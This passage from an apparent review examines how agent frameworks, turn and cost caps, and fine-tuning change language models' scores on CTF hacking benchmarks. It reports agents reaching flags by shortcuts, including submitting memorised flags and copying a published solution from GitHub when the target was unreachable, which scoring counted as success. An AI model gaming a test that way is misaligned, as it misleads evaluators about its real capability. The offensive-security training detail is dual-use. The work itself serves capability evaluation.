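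The prompt forbids the model from starting interactive programs directly, including the standard debugger, text editors and Python's interactive mode. It also recommends a five-second limit on network commands that might hang.

Turtayev and colleagues banned interactive programs too, but offered no replacement, because they wanted a simpler and more reliable agent. Their agent still outscored EnIGMA on InterCode-CTF, though with up to five attempts per task. They report that GPT-4o managed well without an editor, using basic shell commands to change files. Zhuo and colleagues also warn that models given EnIGMA's special tools may not use them regularly.

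### What EnIGMA+ changed

Zhuo and colleagues needed to test many models on more than 300 tasks. EnIGMA ran the tasks one after another and took one to three days per model. Their modified version, EnIGMA+, runs them in parallel and finishes in under five hours. Pass@5 requires five attempts at every task, which would take 5 to 15 days per model in EnIGMA and about one day in EnIGMA+.

EnIGMA+ gives each container its own network interface and isolated environment so that tasks can run in parallel. Many CTF tasks include a server that the model must reach at a fixed address, and two tasks running at once might otherwise use the same address.

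EnIGMA+ also replaced the language-model summariser with a simpler one. Decompiled code can be longer than some models' context windows, so the original summariser failed on the outputs that most needed shortening. This would have hurt models with small context windows most.

The other change in EnIGMA+ was to replace EnIGMA's limit of 3 dollars per run with a limit of 40 turns. Zhuo and colleagues say that this gives models with different prices the same conditions. They cite SWE-agent as a precedent, but SWE-agent had a limit of 4 dollars per task. When a run reached that limit, SWE-agent submitted whatever edits the model had made, which might be enough to pass, whereas a CTF agent that reaches its cost limit without finding the flag has nothing to submit.

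### What three dollars buys

Developers charge for closed models by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. The framework sends the history again on every turn, so each turn costs more than the one before. If the framework keeps the whole history and there is no discount for repeated text, a run of T turns costs

C(T) = p_in × [bT + gT(T − 1)/2] + p_out × rT

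Here b is the length of the opening prompt, g is the text that each turn adds to the history and r is the length of the model's reply, all in tokens. The prices per token are p_in for reading and p_out for writing. Suppose b is 5,000, g is 1,500 and r is 300. The table applies the formula to three invented sets of prices:

| Price per million tokens read / written | Full turns for 3 dollars | Cost of 40 turns |
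|---|---|---|
| $10 / $30 | 16 | $14.06 |
| $3 / $15 | 32 | $4.29 |
| $0.10 / $0.30 | 196 | $0.14 |

Under the dollar cap, the most expensive model gets 16 turns and the cheapest gets 196. The cheapest model costs 100 times less per token read but gets only about 12 times as many turns, because the cost of a run grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If the cheapest model's context window holds 128,000 tokens, it is full after turn 83, so the model would not reach 196 turns.

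Open-weight models are often cheaper, so a dollar cap tends to help them. But they have no single price, since anyone can host them. The same cap could allow a model more turns with one hosting company than with another, and a model run on a laboratory's own server may have no price per token. Zhuo and colleagues used the lowest price listed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, when they compared costs.

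Actual costs vary at least as widely as those in the table. *AIRTBench* (2025) tests models on attacking AI systems, and an average run on one of its challenges cost 9 cents with Meta's open-weight Llama 4, 5.09 dollars with GPT-4o and 27.95 dollars with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 cost 7.92 dollars, more than GPT-4o, so a 3-dollar cap would not have favored every open-weight model.

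*D-CIPHER* (2025) presents a framework that divides the work between a planner and several executors. With GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, the tasks it solved cost between a tenth and a half as much as those EnIGMA solved, so the same 3 dollars would go further.

### How much the cap changes the score

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash had a success rate of 86.4 percent on Cybench with a budget of $2.10. Replaying the same runs with a cap of $0.80 lowered the rate to 76.1 percent. The model and its commands were identical, so the lower cap alone accounts for the drop of about ten points.

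The evidence on EnIGMA itself is weaker. *CTFusion* (2026) ran it with three closed models and found that reaching the cost limit was among the most common reasons for failure. EnIGMA was more likely than D-CIPHER to use up its budget because its agents explored more. But a stuck agent will use up any budget, so this does not show that a higher limit would have produced more flags.

A comparison across papers suggests that the cost limit hurt at least one expensive model. In *CTFusion*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with EnIGMA solved 12.2 percent of NYU CTF Bench in up to three attempts per task. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pass@1 of 16.7 percent for the model in EnIGMA+, with 40 turns and no cost limit. Extra attempts should raise a score, so the lower *CTFusion* result is consistent with the limit cutting off the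 model's longer runs, but the two experiments may also have differed in the version of Claude and the set of tasks.

For most successful runs, though, neither cap matters much. Zhuo and colleagues examined about 1,000 successful runs in EnIGMA+ by two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, on the practice tasks in CTF-Dojo. Most took 5 to 15 turns, and a smaller number took up to 40. InterCode-CTF's limit of ten turns falls in the middle of the 5-to-15 range and would have ended some of these runs early. The data can't show how many tasks needed more than 40 turns, because the framework stops runs at that point.

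The costs support a similar conclusion. *Cyber-Zero* reports a cost of $44.44 for the tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved and $0.23 for those that Qwen3-32B solved. The paper calls the Claude figure an average, but it must be a total, because a single 40-turn run could hardly cost $44. Claude solved about 140 tasks, at around 32 cents each, and Qwen3-32B solved 71, at about a third of a cent each. Both averages are far below $3.

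A turn cap also has a bias, because the amount of work in a turn varies. One model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before each command while another writes a sentence, and both use one turn. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark of security weaknesses in real software, limits both turns and tokens. Its standard agents get 50 model calls, each with at most 8,192 input tokens and 8,192 output tokens. This makes conditions more equal, but a model that could use a longer history can't benefit from that ability.

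Whether to cap turns or cost depends on the purpose of the test. A turn cap suits a comparison of how well two models act within the same number of steps. Estimating what an attacker could do with 100 dollars requires the cost, and at a third of a cent per solved task, that budget would cover many failed attempts with a cheap model.

### Where weaker models break

EnIGMA's tools work only if the model writes its commands in exactly the required form. Each reply must contain one command. An edit needs the right line numbers, a closing marker and correct indentation.

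Even strong models lose points over reply format. Turtayev and colleagues' best agent used a GPT-4o feature that forces replies into a fixed structure. When they went back to InterCode's method of extracting commands from ordinary text, the agent solved 73 of 85 tasks instead of 81. SWE-agent responds to a malformed reply by sending the model an error message and asking again until it gets a valid one. This corrects occasional mistakes but can't help a model that makes the same mistake every time.

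SWE-agent-LM-7B, a small open-weight model fine-tuned for software repair, solved none of the tasks in EnIGMA+. Zhuo and colleagues read its runs and found that it failed to follow basic instructions, and they suspect that it was overfitted to software tasks. Its practice with SWE-agent's style of tools evidently did not carry over to a security framework that includes them. In *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark based on 1,507 vulnerabilities in real software, models specialised in software engineering also did badly, with success rates of 2 percent or less.

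The rule of one command per turn makes ordinary work slow. The model needs three turns to create a script file, insert the text and run it, and at least two more to fix each mistake. A model that needs several corrections can use half of its 40 turns on two or three scripts.

Editing by line number makes such mistakes more likely. Every insertion shifts the numbers of the lines below it, so a model that relies on an old view of the file may overwrite the wrong lines. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes current best practice as an editor in which the model instead quotes the exact text to replace. This needs no line numbers, though the model still has to copy the old text correctly.

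Context length was the most obvious barrier in 2024. Yang and colleagues tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder in SWE-agent and called their performance "subpar". The prompt and history in the cost example above would fill Llama 3's 8,000-token context by the third turn. Llama 3.1 could read 128,000 tokens, so this barrier did not last long.

Weaker models also gain less from the loop itself. In the original *InterCode* experiments, GPT-4 scored 9.1 percent on database tasks with a single try, and StarChat-16B, an early open-weight model, scored 8.9 percent. With up to ten turns and feedback after each, GPT-4 reached 73.7 percent and StarChat 9.7. The difference was smaller on command-line tasks, where GPT-4 gained about 15 points and StarChat 6. CTF agents depend on the same ability to read an error and try something else, although these tasks did not involve hacking.

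Zhuo and colleagues measured the opposite behavior in EnIGMA+ by counting runs in which a model issued the same command three times in a row. On NYU CTF Bench this happened in 44 percent of runs with Qwen3-8B, 27 percent with the 14-billion-parameter version and 23 percent with the 32-billion one. On the easier InterCode-CTF tasks the rates were 36, 11 and 7 percent. To reduce randomness, they had the models always pick the most likely next word, which probably contributed to the repetition. If a command fails and the history barely changes, the most likely next command may be the same one again. A little randomness might have let the smaller models break out of the loop.

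## How much the framework adds when the model stays the same

Comparing two complete frameworks shows only the combined effect of the dozens of settings in which they differ. Turtayev and colleagues instead improved one agent in stages and then removed its parts one at a time, testing each version on the same 85 InterCode-CTF tasks. Their study is the clearest breakdown of what a framework contributes on hacking tasks, but it covers only closed OpenAI models. The evidence on open-weight models comes from smaller experiments, most of which vary a single setting.

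### From 26 tasks to 81

The experiments started with the original InterCode-CTF agent, which allows ten turns and cuts outputs to 500 characters. GPT-4o chose the commands in every version tested.

| Agent | Model that writes the plan | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 1 | 26 |
| Original | none | 10 | 43 |
| Improved | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| Improved | o1-preview | 5 | 81 |

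GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. If every task had been equally hard, a model with a 31 percent chance on each attempt would have solved 97 percent of them at least once in ten. GPT-4o solved 51 percent, so the tasks must have differed a great deal in difficulty. It solved some on a lucky attempt and failed 42 in all ten attempts.

The improved agent solved most of those 42. It keeps the whole history of a run, allows 30 turns and has more security tools installed. On each turn, GPT-4o writes a short thought about the last output before it chooses a command. This method is called ReAct (for reasoning and acting). Once per run, before turn 12, a model also writes a plan.

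The improved agent solved 79 tasks and the earlier one solved 43, so the improved agent solved at least 36 tasks that GPT-4o had previously failed in all ten attempts. The framework therefore added about 42 percentage points. The gain would probably be larger with equal numbers of attempts, because the improved agent had only five. Having the stronger o1-preview write the plan added just two tasks.

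The choice of model mattered less than the choice of agent. In one attempt with the original agent, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks, the older GPT-4 solved 40 and o1-preview solved 49, a range of 23 tasks. These results alone would also suggest that GPT-4o was worse at hacking than GPT-4. Turtayev and colleagues didn't report GPT-4's score in the improved agent, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o would have beaten it there.

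### What each part is worth

To find out which changes mattered, Turtayev and colleagues altered one thing at a time in the agent that had solved 81 tasks:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, of 85 | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini chooses the commands | 71 | 10 |
| Commands taken from ordinary text, no fixed reply structure | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No plan | 78 | 3 |
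| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| No extra software in the container | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Most of these losses are too small to interpret. If a change had no effect, a task whose result flipped between two runs would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Four flips would then all be losses by chance one time in 16, and eight would all be losses one time in 256, so only the reply format and the choice of model have a clear effect.

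The ten-turn limit may have lost the four tasks partly because the plan comes just before turn 12, so the agent would never reach it unless the researchers moved it. Even so, extra turns weren't the main cause of the improvement. With five attempts of ten turns, the agent had at most 50 turns per task and solved 77 tasks, while the original agent had up to 100 turns per task over ten attempts and solved 43.

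The losses from removing framework changes also add up to only 21 tasks, while the improved agent solved 38 more tasks than the original. This total leaves out the change of planner, which the row without a plan already covers. Part of the difference is due to changes that have no row. Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but they never removed it from the final agent, and they didn't test the full history or the longer outputs separately. The remaining parts can also make up for a missing one. A model without the right tool may be able to write a script that does the same job, and with five attempts it has to manage this only once.

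A weaker model in a better framework outperformed a stronger one. GPT-4o-mini, using plans from o1-preview, solved 71 tasks in five attempts, while GPT-4o with the original agent solved 43 in ten.

### Did a simple agent beat EnIGMA?

Turtayev and colleagues conclude that elaborate frameworks are unnecessary, because their agent solved 81 of 85 tasks and EnIGMA solved 72 of 100. The difference in task sets alone makes the size of this lead uncertain. EnIGMA solved between 67 and 85 percent of the 85 shared tasks, depending on how many of its 72 solved tasks were among the 15 that Turtayev and colleagues dropped, so the lead is between 10 and 28 points. Twelve of the dropped tasks needed websites that have since disappeared, and if those sites were already offline when EnIGMA was tested, the lead is close to 10 points.

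Their agent also had five attempts per task. An early version using only GPT-4o and ten turns solved 83 percent of the tasks, which is within EnIGMA's possible range. They don't say how many attempts that version had. If it had one, the simple design roughly matched EnIGMA, and the repeated attempts and later additions produced the lead. They also don't name the model behind EnIGMA's score of 72, so it may have been a different one.

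The tasks also left little room for EnIGMA's special tools to help. Its debugger is most useful for binary exploitation, and only one of the 85 tasks was in that category. A debugger can also help with reverse engineering, but the simple agent solved 25 of the 26 tasks in that category. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o didn't need interactive tools for high-school tasks, but it is little evidence about harder ones.

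Memorised flags could also explain the high score. In one experiment, an agent that submitted flags without doing the tasks got nine right. Counting all nine as failures would lower the best score from 81 to 72 of 85, which is still far above 43. GPT-4o had the same memory in both agents, so memory alone can't explain why it did so much better in one of them. Memory might explain a little of the difference, because an agent with more turns has more chances to try a remembered flag.

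The clearest sign of a problem was that, in one task, the agent used a website address from a different task, found a flag there and submitted it. The address wasn't in the materials for the task the agent was working on, so it may have come from training data.

### How agents reach a flag

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) later studied this problem on a much larger scale. It ran six models in D-CIPHER on 240 tasks from InterCode-CTF, Cybench and two other collections. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, a program reconstructed the run from its log, found where the flag first appeared, and used a language model to judge whether the agent had attacked the target before that point.

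The agent carried out an attack before obtaining 72.9 percent of the flags. It worked out another 10.9 percent by reasoning, which human reviewers accepted as a real solution. The remaining 16.2 percent involved neither. Most of those flags were exposed somewhere the agent could read them, and only 17 flags came from a remembered or looked-up answer. Memorisation was therefore rarer than feared, at least among flags whose source can be identified from the logs.

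In one of the 17 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine for an InterCode-CTF task. It then described the task as "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website for a Cybench task, so it found the organisers' published solution on GitHub and copied the flag. Ordinary scoring counts both runs as successes.

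The classification depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as an attack. Security researchers who re-examined a sample of 92 runs agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts that a solution was real, but with only 86.7 percent of the verdicts that there was no attack. An agent that reads an exposed flag has done nothing wrong, because the fault is in the task and a human player would have done the same.

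Counting only flags with an attack behind them lowered the six models' scores by similar amounts, 17.4 to 22.6 percent. The reduction differed more between benchmarks, at 29.8 percent on InterCode-CTF and 11.4 percent on CTFTiny. If the same reductions applied to GPT-4o in 2024, both of its InterCode-CTF scores would fall, but most of the gap between the original and improved agents would remain. But Milner and colleagues used only one framework, so they couldn't test whether a more capable framework finds more shortcuts.

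Internet access probably inflates a framework's measured contribution. Milner and colleagues cite a result from *CTFusion* in which adding web search to an agent raised its score from 12.59 to 24.07 percent, and several of the submitted flags came from public solutions. By the definition used here, the framework contributed 11.5 percentage points, but some of that gain came from finding answers online.

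### Eight models in HackSynth

Most experiments with open-weight models test several models in one framework, so they can't measure the framework's contribution directly, but some of them vary the framework's settings. *HackSynth* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2024) describes an agent with two modules. A planner writes one command at a time, and a summariser adds the result to a running summary, which is the planner's only record of earlier steps. The paper tests the agent on 120 picoCTF tasks and 80 from OverTheWire, a practice site where each level leads to the next. Each model had 20 turns per task.

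| Model | picoCTF tasks solved, of 120 | OverTheWire tasks solved, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 41 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 29 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27 | 23 |
| Qwen2-72B | 25 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 11 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18 | 14 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 14 | 11 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 7 |

The turn limit affected the ranking. After three turns, Llama 3.1 70B had solved more picoCTF tasks than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o used the later turns better and finished 14 tasks ahead. The two Phi models, small open-weight models from Microsoft, gained little from extra turns because they kept trying the same approach.

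Turtayev and colleagues raised the limit on how much output the agent sees from 500 to 3,500 characters, expecting this to help GPT-4o. With Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini, Muzsai and colleagues found that picoCTF scores peaked at a limit of 250 characters and fell at higher limits. They suggest that longer outputs fill the summary with irrelevant material. On OverTheWire they chose a limit of 500, because many outputs there begin with standard text that pushes the useful part past the first 250 characters.

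The two results are compatible, since Turtayev and colleagues never tested their limit separately and HackSynth's limit applies to what the summariser reads. They suggest that a setting chosen for a strong model can be wrong for a small one. The limit that worked best for the small models would have made it very hard for GPT-4o to read a long script.

Muzsai and colleagues also found that HackSynth did 38 percent better when the model drew each word at random according to its probabilities than when it always took the most likely one. Raising the temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely words more often, left scores stable up to 1 and lowered them beyond that. At a temperature of 2, the agent's commands broke its own container before it had attempted 100 tasks.

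Replies without a usable command made up 27 percent of Phi-3-mini's output, usually because it got the required format wrong, and 15 percent of GPT-4o's, because it refused on ethical grounds. Changing the prompt might have recovered some of these turns for both models.

### Two small models and the cost of trying again

*Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) is the most direct test of a framework on open-weight models, but also one of the smallest. It used two of Google's Gemma 4 models, E2B and the larger E4B, compressed to run in less than 6 gigabytes of memory. It compared a plain command loop with a design that splits the work between two agents running the same model. The Explorer proposes a strategy, and the Worker tries it in a fresh conversation and returns a summary, so the Explorer never sees the long outputs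 of failed attempts.

On its own, the Explorer did worse than the plain loop on very simple tasks because it overcomplicated them. Nordio and Lotto therefore ran the plain loop first and started the Explorer only if the loop gave up. On a modified version of InterCode-CTF, this raised E4B's success rate from 23 to 39 percent and E2B's from 14 to 19 percent.

Part of that gain comes from trying again. The combined system makes one plain attempt and then several more, so it should beat a single attempt even if the Explorer's advice doesn't help. Nordio and Lotto allowed for this by also giving the plain loop up to five attempts.

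| Strategy | E2B: tasks solved (%) | E2B: tokens per task | E4B: tasks solved (%) | E4B: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1 attempt | 14 | 2,420 | 25 | 2,525 |
| Plain, 2 attempts | 20 | 4,799 | 31 | 5,262 |
| Plain, 3 attempts | 22 | 7,136 | 35 | 7,941 |
| Plain, 4 attempts | 23 | 9,400 | 38 | 10,875 |
| Plain, 5 attempts | 25 | 11,815 | 41 | 13,473 |
| Plain, then Explorer | 19 | 8,031 | 39 | 8,653 |

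The Explorer was not worth using with the smaller model, since two plain attempts solved slightly more tasks with 40 percent fewer tokens. For E4B, Nordio and Lotto claim the combined system is more efficient because it did as well as four plain attempts with about 2,200 fewer tokens.

That advantage may come from how tokens were counted. The plain loop's total included every attempt, even those made after it had found the flag, while the combined system stopped at its first success. If the plain loop had also stopped there, E4B would have needed on average 1 + 0.75 + 0.69 + 0.65 = 3.09 attempts with a limit of four, because 75 percent of tasks would go to a second attempt, 69 percent to a third and 65 percent to a fourth. At about 2,720 tokens per attempt, that is 8,400 tokens per task for a 38 percent solve rate, almost exactly what the combined system achieved. This estimate assumes that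 failed attempts use no more tokens than successful ones. If they use more, the Explorer keeps some of its advantage.

Nordio and Lotto also report that, with E4B, the combined system solved 18.5 percent of the tasks that the plain loop failed, but this comparison gives the plain loop only one attempt. In their results, splitting the work gave E4B roughly no benefit and made E2B perform worse when both strategies could retry.

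### Four frameworks on Cybench

*Cybench* compares frameworks on harder tasks, but only with closed models. Zhang and colleagues ran three open-weight models in their standard agent and kept the framework comparison for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two strongest. The standard agent has to write a reflection, a plan and a log before each command. The action-only version leaves these out, another version gives the model a live terminal, and another adds web search. Each had three attempts at the 40 tasks:

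| Framework | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: tasks solved | GPT-4o: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 | 7 |
| Action only | 6 | 5 |
| Live terminal | 8 | 4 |
| Web search | 8 | 6 |

No framework changed either model's score by more than three tasks. Giving GPT-4o three attempts instead of one in the standard agent had raised its score from five to seven, so the frameworks made about as much difference as two more attempts.

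The logs are better evidence than the totals. In the live terminal, a command runs only if the model ends it with a line break. In one run, GPT-4o left out the line break, repeated the mistake for eight more turns, added it once and then forgot it again. In another task, the flag is hidden in two pieces. With the standard agent, GPT-4o noted in its reflection that it had decoded only part of the flag, and kept looking. In all three action-only runs, it submitted the wrong flag without looking for the missing piece.

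The live terminal helped Claude more when Zhang and colleagues also supplied the subtasks. Claude then captured 11 flags, compared with 7 in the standard agent. One of those 11 had taken the fastest human team more than two hours. With the same help, GPT-4o solved one task fewer in the live terminal than in the standard agent. The two models had started level, so the difference depended on whether the model could operate the interface, not on its general strength.

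### What a solution hint is worth

A framework can also supply knowledge. Zhuo and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with CTF-Dojo, their collection of 658 practice tasks. They found at least one write-up, a solution that players publish after a competition, for 150 of the tasks. They deleted any flags from the text and ran six models in EnIGMA+ with and without a write-up at the start of the prompt.

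The last column below compares odds, the number of solved tasks divided by the number of unsolved ones. A model that solves 50 percent of the tasks has odds of 1, and one that solves 67 percent has odds of about 2.

| Model | Without hints (%) | With hints (%) | Gain in points | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 36.2 | 46.4 | 10.2 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
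| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 33.0 | 39.7 | 6.7 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.4 | 33.9 | 3.5 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9 | 32.5 | 8.6 | 1.36 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2 | 24.3 | 7.1 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9 | 21.1 | 8.2 | 1.64 | 1.81 |

The percentages are shares of all 658 tasks, but only 150 had a hint, so the effect on those tasks must have been much larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 67 more tasks with hints, a gain of 45 percentage points on the hinted tasks if all 67 were among them. The same calculation gives 36 points for Qwen3-14B and 15 for DeepSeek-V3. There is no obvious reason why DeepSeek-V3 gained so little.

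Each write-up explains how to solve the specific task, so these gains overstate what a framework could add by looking up general documentation. But they show that lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. Even with a write-up in the prompt for nearly a quarter of the tasks, Qwen3-14B solved fewer of them than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did without any.

### Do frameworks help weak or strong models more?

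Which model gains most from a framework can depend on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of scores. If a framework doubled every model's odds of solving a task, a model that solves 5 percent of tasks would rise to 9.5 percent, one that solves 50 percent to 67, and one that solves 90 percent to 95. The middle model would gain the most points, about 17 compared with about 5 for each of the others. The weakest would gain the most as a ratio, since its score would nearly double while the strongest model's would rise by about a twentieth. Frameworks may therefore appear to favor weak models only because those models' scores were low to begin with.

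In the hint experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most points, but Qwen3-14B had the largest gain relative to its starting score. Qwen3-14B still ranks first when gains are measured in odds, which allow for low starting scores, but there is no steady trend across the other five models.

In Nordio and Lotto's comparison with a single plain attempt, the stronger model, E4B, gained more on every measure. E4B gained 16 points, with a score ratio of 1.7 and an odds ratio of 2.1, while E2B gained 5 points, with both ratios at 1.4. In HackSynth, GPT-4o also gained more than the small models from the same extra turns.

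These results may differ because the models received different kinds of help. Written knowledge raised the scores of weak and strong models by similar numbers of points, which is a larger proportional gain for the weak models. More turns or an extra agent to direct helped mainly the models that could already change course after a failure. This interpretation is based on a few experiments with different tasks, and a single study that gave weak and strong models both kinds of help could overturn it.

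PentestGPT's task trees helped GPT-4 but not the much stronger GPT-5.2. So the models that gain most may be those that can use such help but still need it.

Several 2026 studies test the same models in different frameworks, but most use software or office tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding frameworks, then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching frameworks changed about as many task results as rerunning the same one. Where they could put an upper limit on the difference between two frameworks, that limit was 2 to 5 points. The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode, an open-source framework, was 8 to 9 points behind on one model and 14 ahead on another.

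The effects are much larger when one of the frameworks suits the task badly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in SWE-agent and 34 percent in a general-purpose framework, while GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 percent. Both models lost 34 points, which was half of Claude's score and about three quarters of GPT-5's. Turtayev and colleagues' improvement over the original InterCode-CTF agent is probably another such case, because the original agent's limits of ten turns and 500 characters were severe. When both frameworks are adequate, the differences seem to be small.

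*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on a live hacking competition in which several agents used three different Claude models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the choice between the two leading agents mattered little, as a proprietary security agent scored 4,900 points and the general coding assistant Claude Code scored 4,600. The Cybench agent never scored more than 900 with any of the models, less than a fifth of either score. A good framework didn't make up for a weak model either, since the proprietary agent's score dropped sharply with Claude Haiku 3.5.

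It is still unclear whether newer models depend less on the framework. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects software-repair scores that range across frameworks from 33.6 to 53.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range covers two models, so the framework's share of it may be even smaller. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark that found weaker models more sensitive to the framework. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested eight models in four frameworks and reports a counterexample. The success rate of the open-weight model GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point, whereas the largest variation for any model was 22.5 points.

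*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, found that changing the framework affected a model's consistency more than its best result. The largest change in any model's best score from three attempts was 0.035. Moving Kimi-K2.7-Code, from the open-weight Kimi family, out of Claude Code and into its developer's own framework raised its average score over three attempts by 0.055, while the same kind of move raised GPT-5.5's by 0.019. An average over attempts is closer to Pass@1 than to Pass@5, so a test that allows only one attempt could understate what an open-weight model can do in a framework built for other models.

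## Training open-weight models to work in a framework

Anyone with an open-weight model can also adapt it to the framework, usually by fine-tuning it on records of successful runs. Each record contains every command and output from a run that ended with the correct flag. At each turn in the record, training shows the model the history so far and adjusts its parameters to make the next recorded command more likely. This trains the model in finding flags, using the framework's command format, and recovering from errors.

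Users of a closed model can rewrite the prompts and rebuild the framework, but only the developer can change the parameters. Some developers sell fine-tuning, but they decide which models it covers and what data they accept. Developers also restrict the use of their models' output to train other models. Zhuo and colleagues say this is why they did not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to produce training records for CTF-Dojo, and used the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder instead.

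### Where the records come from

Organisers often take CTF tasks offline after a competition, which leaves little for a model to practise on. Players' published solutions stay online, and *Cyber-Zero* reconstructs the contests from them without running any commands. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 plays the competitor, with only the information a competitor would have. Another plays the terminal, using the published solution and the flag to invent plausible output for each command. The terminal can insert a short hint when the competitor gets stuck. Without these hints, the competitor seldom reached the flag.

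Zhuo and colleagues started with 6,188 solutions to 4,610 tasks, excluding competitions whose tasks appear in the three test benchmarks. They generated three runs from each solution and kept those that ended with the correct flag and followed EnIGMA's format. After they dropped the longest runs, 9,464 remained.

The prompt tells the competitor to make mistakes on purpose, so that the records include recoveries. When Zhuo and colleagues instead had one model write each run in a single pass, the records contained few errors. Training on them lowered Qwen3-8B's InterCode-CTF score from 41.8 to 25.3 percent and doubled the share of runs in which it repeated a command three times in a row, to 74 percent. Training on the two-model records raised the score to 64.8 percent and lowered the share of runs with such repetition to 11 percent.

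An invented output may be wrong, so for CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues ran the models in real containers, using 658 old competition tasks from an archive at Arizona State University. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder solved 274 of them. Some of the prompts included solution hints, which the researchers deleted from the records afterwards. They also varied details such as file paths and port numbers between attempts, which raised the number of tasks DeepSeek-V3 solved in four attempts from 156 to 217. They kept at most two successful runs per task, 486 in all.

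### What the training added

Zhuo and colleagues trained the same three Qwen3 models on each collection and tested them in EnIGMA+, with one attempt per task:

| Model | Training records | InterCode-CTF (%) | NYU CTF Bench (%) | Cybench (%) | Pooled score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 41.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| | 486 from CTF-Dojo | 53.8 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| | 9,464 from Cyber-Zero | 64.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 23.2 |
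| Qwen3-14B | none | 60.4 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 20.1 |
| | 486 from CTF-Dojo | 71.4 | 5.7 | 17.5 | 25.7 |
| | 9,464 from Cyber-Zero | 73.6 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| | 486 from CTF-Dojo | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| | 9,464 from Cyber-Zero | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |

Training on Cyber-Zero's records raised the number of tasks Qwen3-32B solved from 71 to 108 out of 323. Of the 37 extra tasks, 15 came from InterCode-CTF, 17 from NYU CTF Bench and 5 from Cybench. Training cut failures by about half on InterCode-CTF, the easy benchmark, from 31 to 16, but by only 9 percent on NYU CTF Bench, from 183 to 166.

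The pooled gain varied little with model size, from 9 to 11.4 points, but size affected which additional tasks the models solved. After training, Qwen3-8B solved 21 more tasks on InterCode-CTF and 9 more on NYU CTF Bench. Qwen3-32B had already solved most of the easy tasks before training, so more of its gains were on hard tasks. The trained Qwen3-8B solved 75 tasks overall, four more than the untrained Qwen3-32B.

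At 32 billion parameters the two collections gave nearly the same result, 108 tasks against 103, although one was almost 20 times larger. Zhuo and colleagues take this as a sign that records from real containers are more useful per run, but the collections also differ in their tasks and in the models that produced them. Their experiment with Qwen3-14B gives a better comparison. After training on only a tenth of the Cyber-Zero tasks, or roughly 950 runs, the model scored 58.2 percent on InterCode-CTF, slightly worse than with no training. After training on 486 runs from real containers, it scored 71.4 percent. That is one model on one benchmark, but a difference of 12 tasks in favor of the smaller collection is unlikely to be due to chance.

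The trained Qwen3-32B also solved more tasks than DeepSeek-V3, which had written all of Cyber-Zero's records and solved 98 tasks itself. This was possible because the records contain only successes, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote them with guidance from published solutions. It would not have found many of those flags alone.

Part of the improvement came from the models getting stuck less often. Across the three benchmarks, the share of runs with repeated commands fell from 46 to 19 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 17 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B.

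Because the models were trained on EnIGMA's format and tested in EnIGMA+, the results cannot separate skill at hacking from skill at using EnIGMA. A good deal of the improvement on InterCode-CTF probably comes from using EnIGMA better, since the tasks are easy and a model that is clumsy with the framework can fail for trivial reasons. Testing the trained models in a framework with different commands would show how much.

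### Why training for software repair did not carry over

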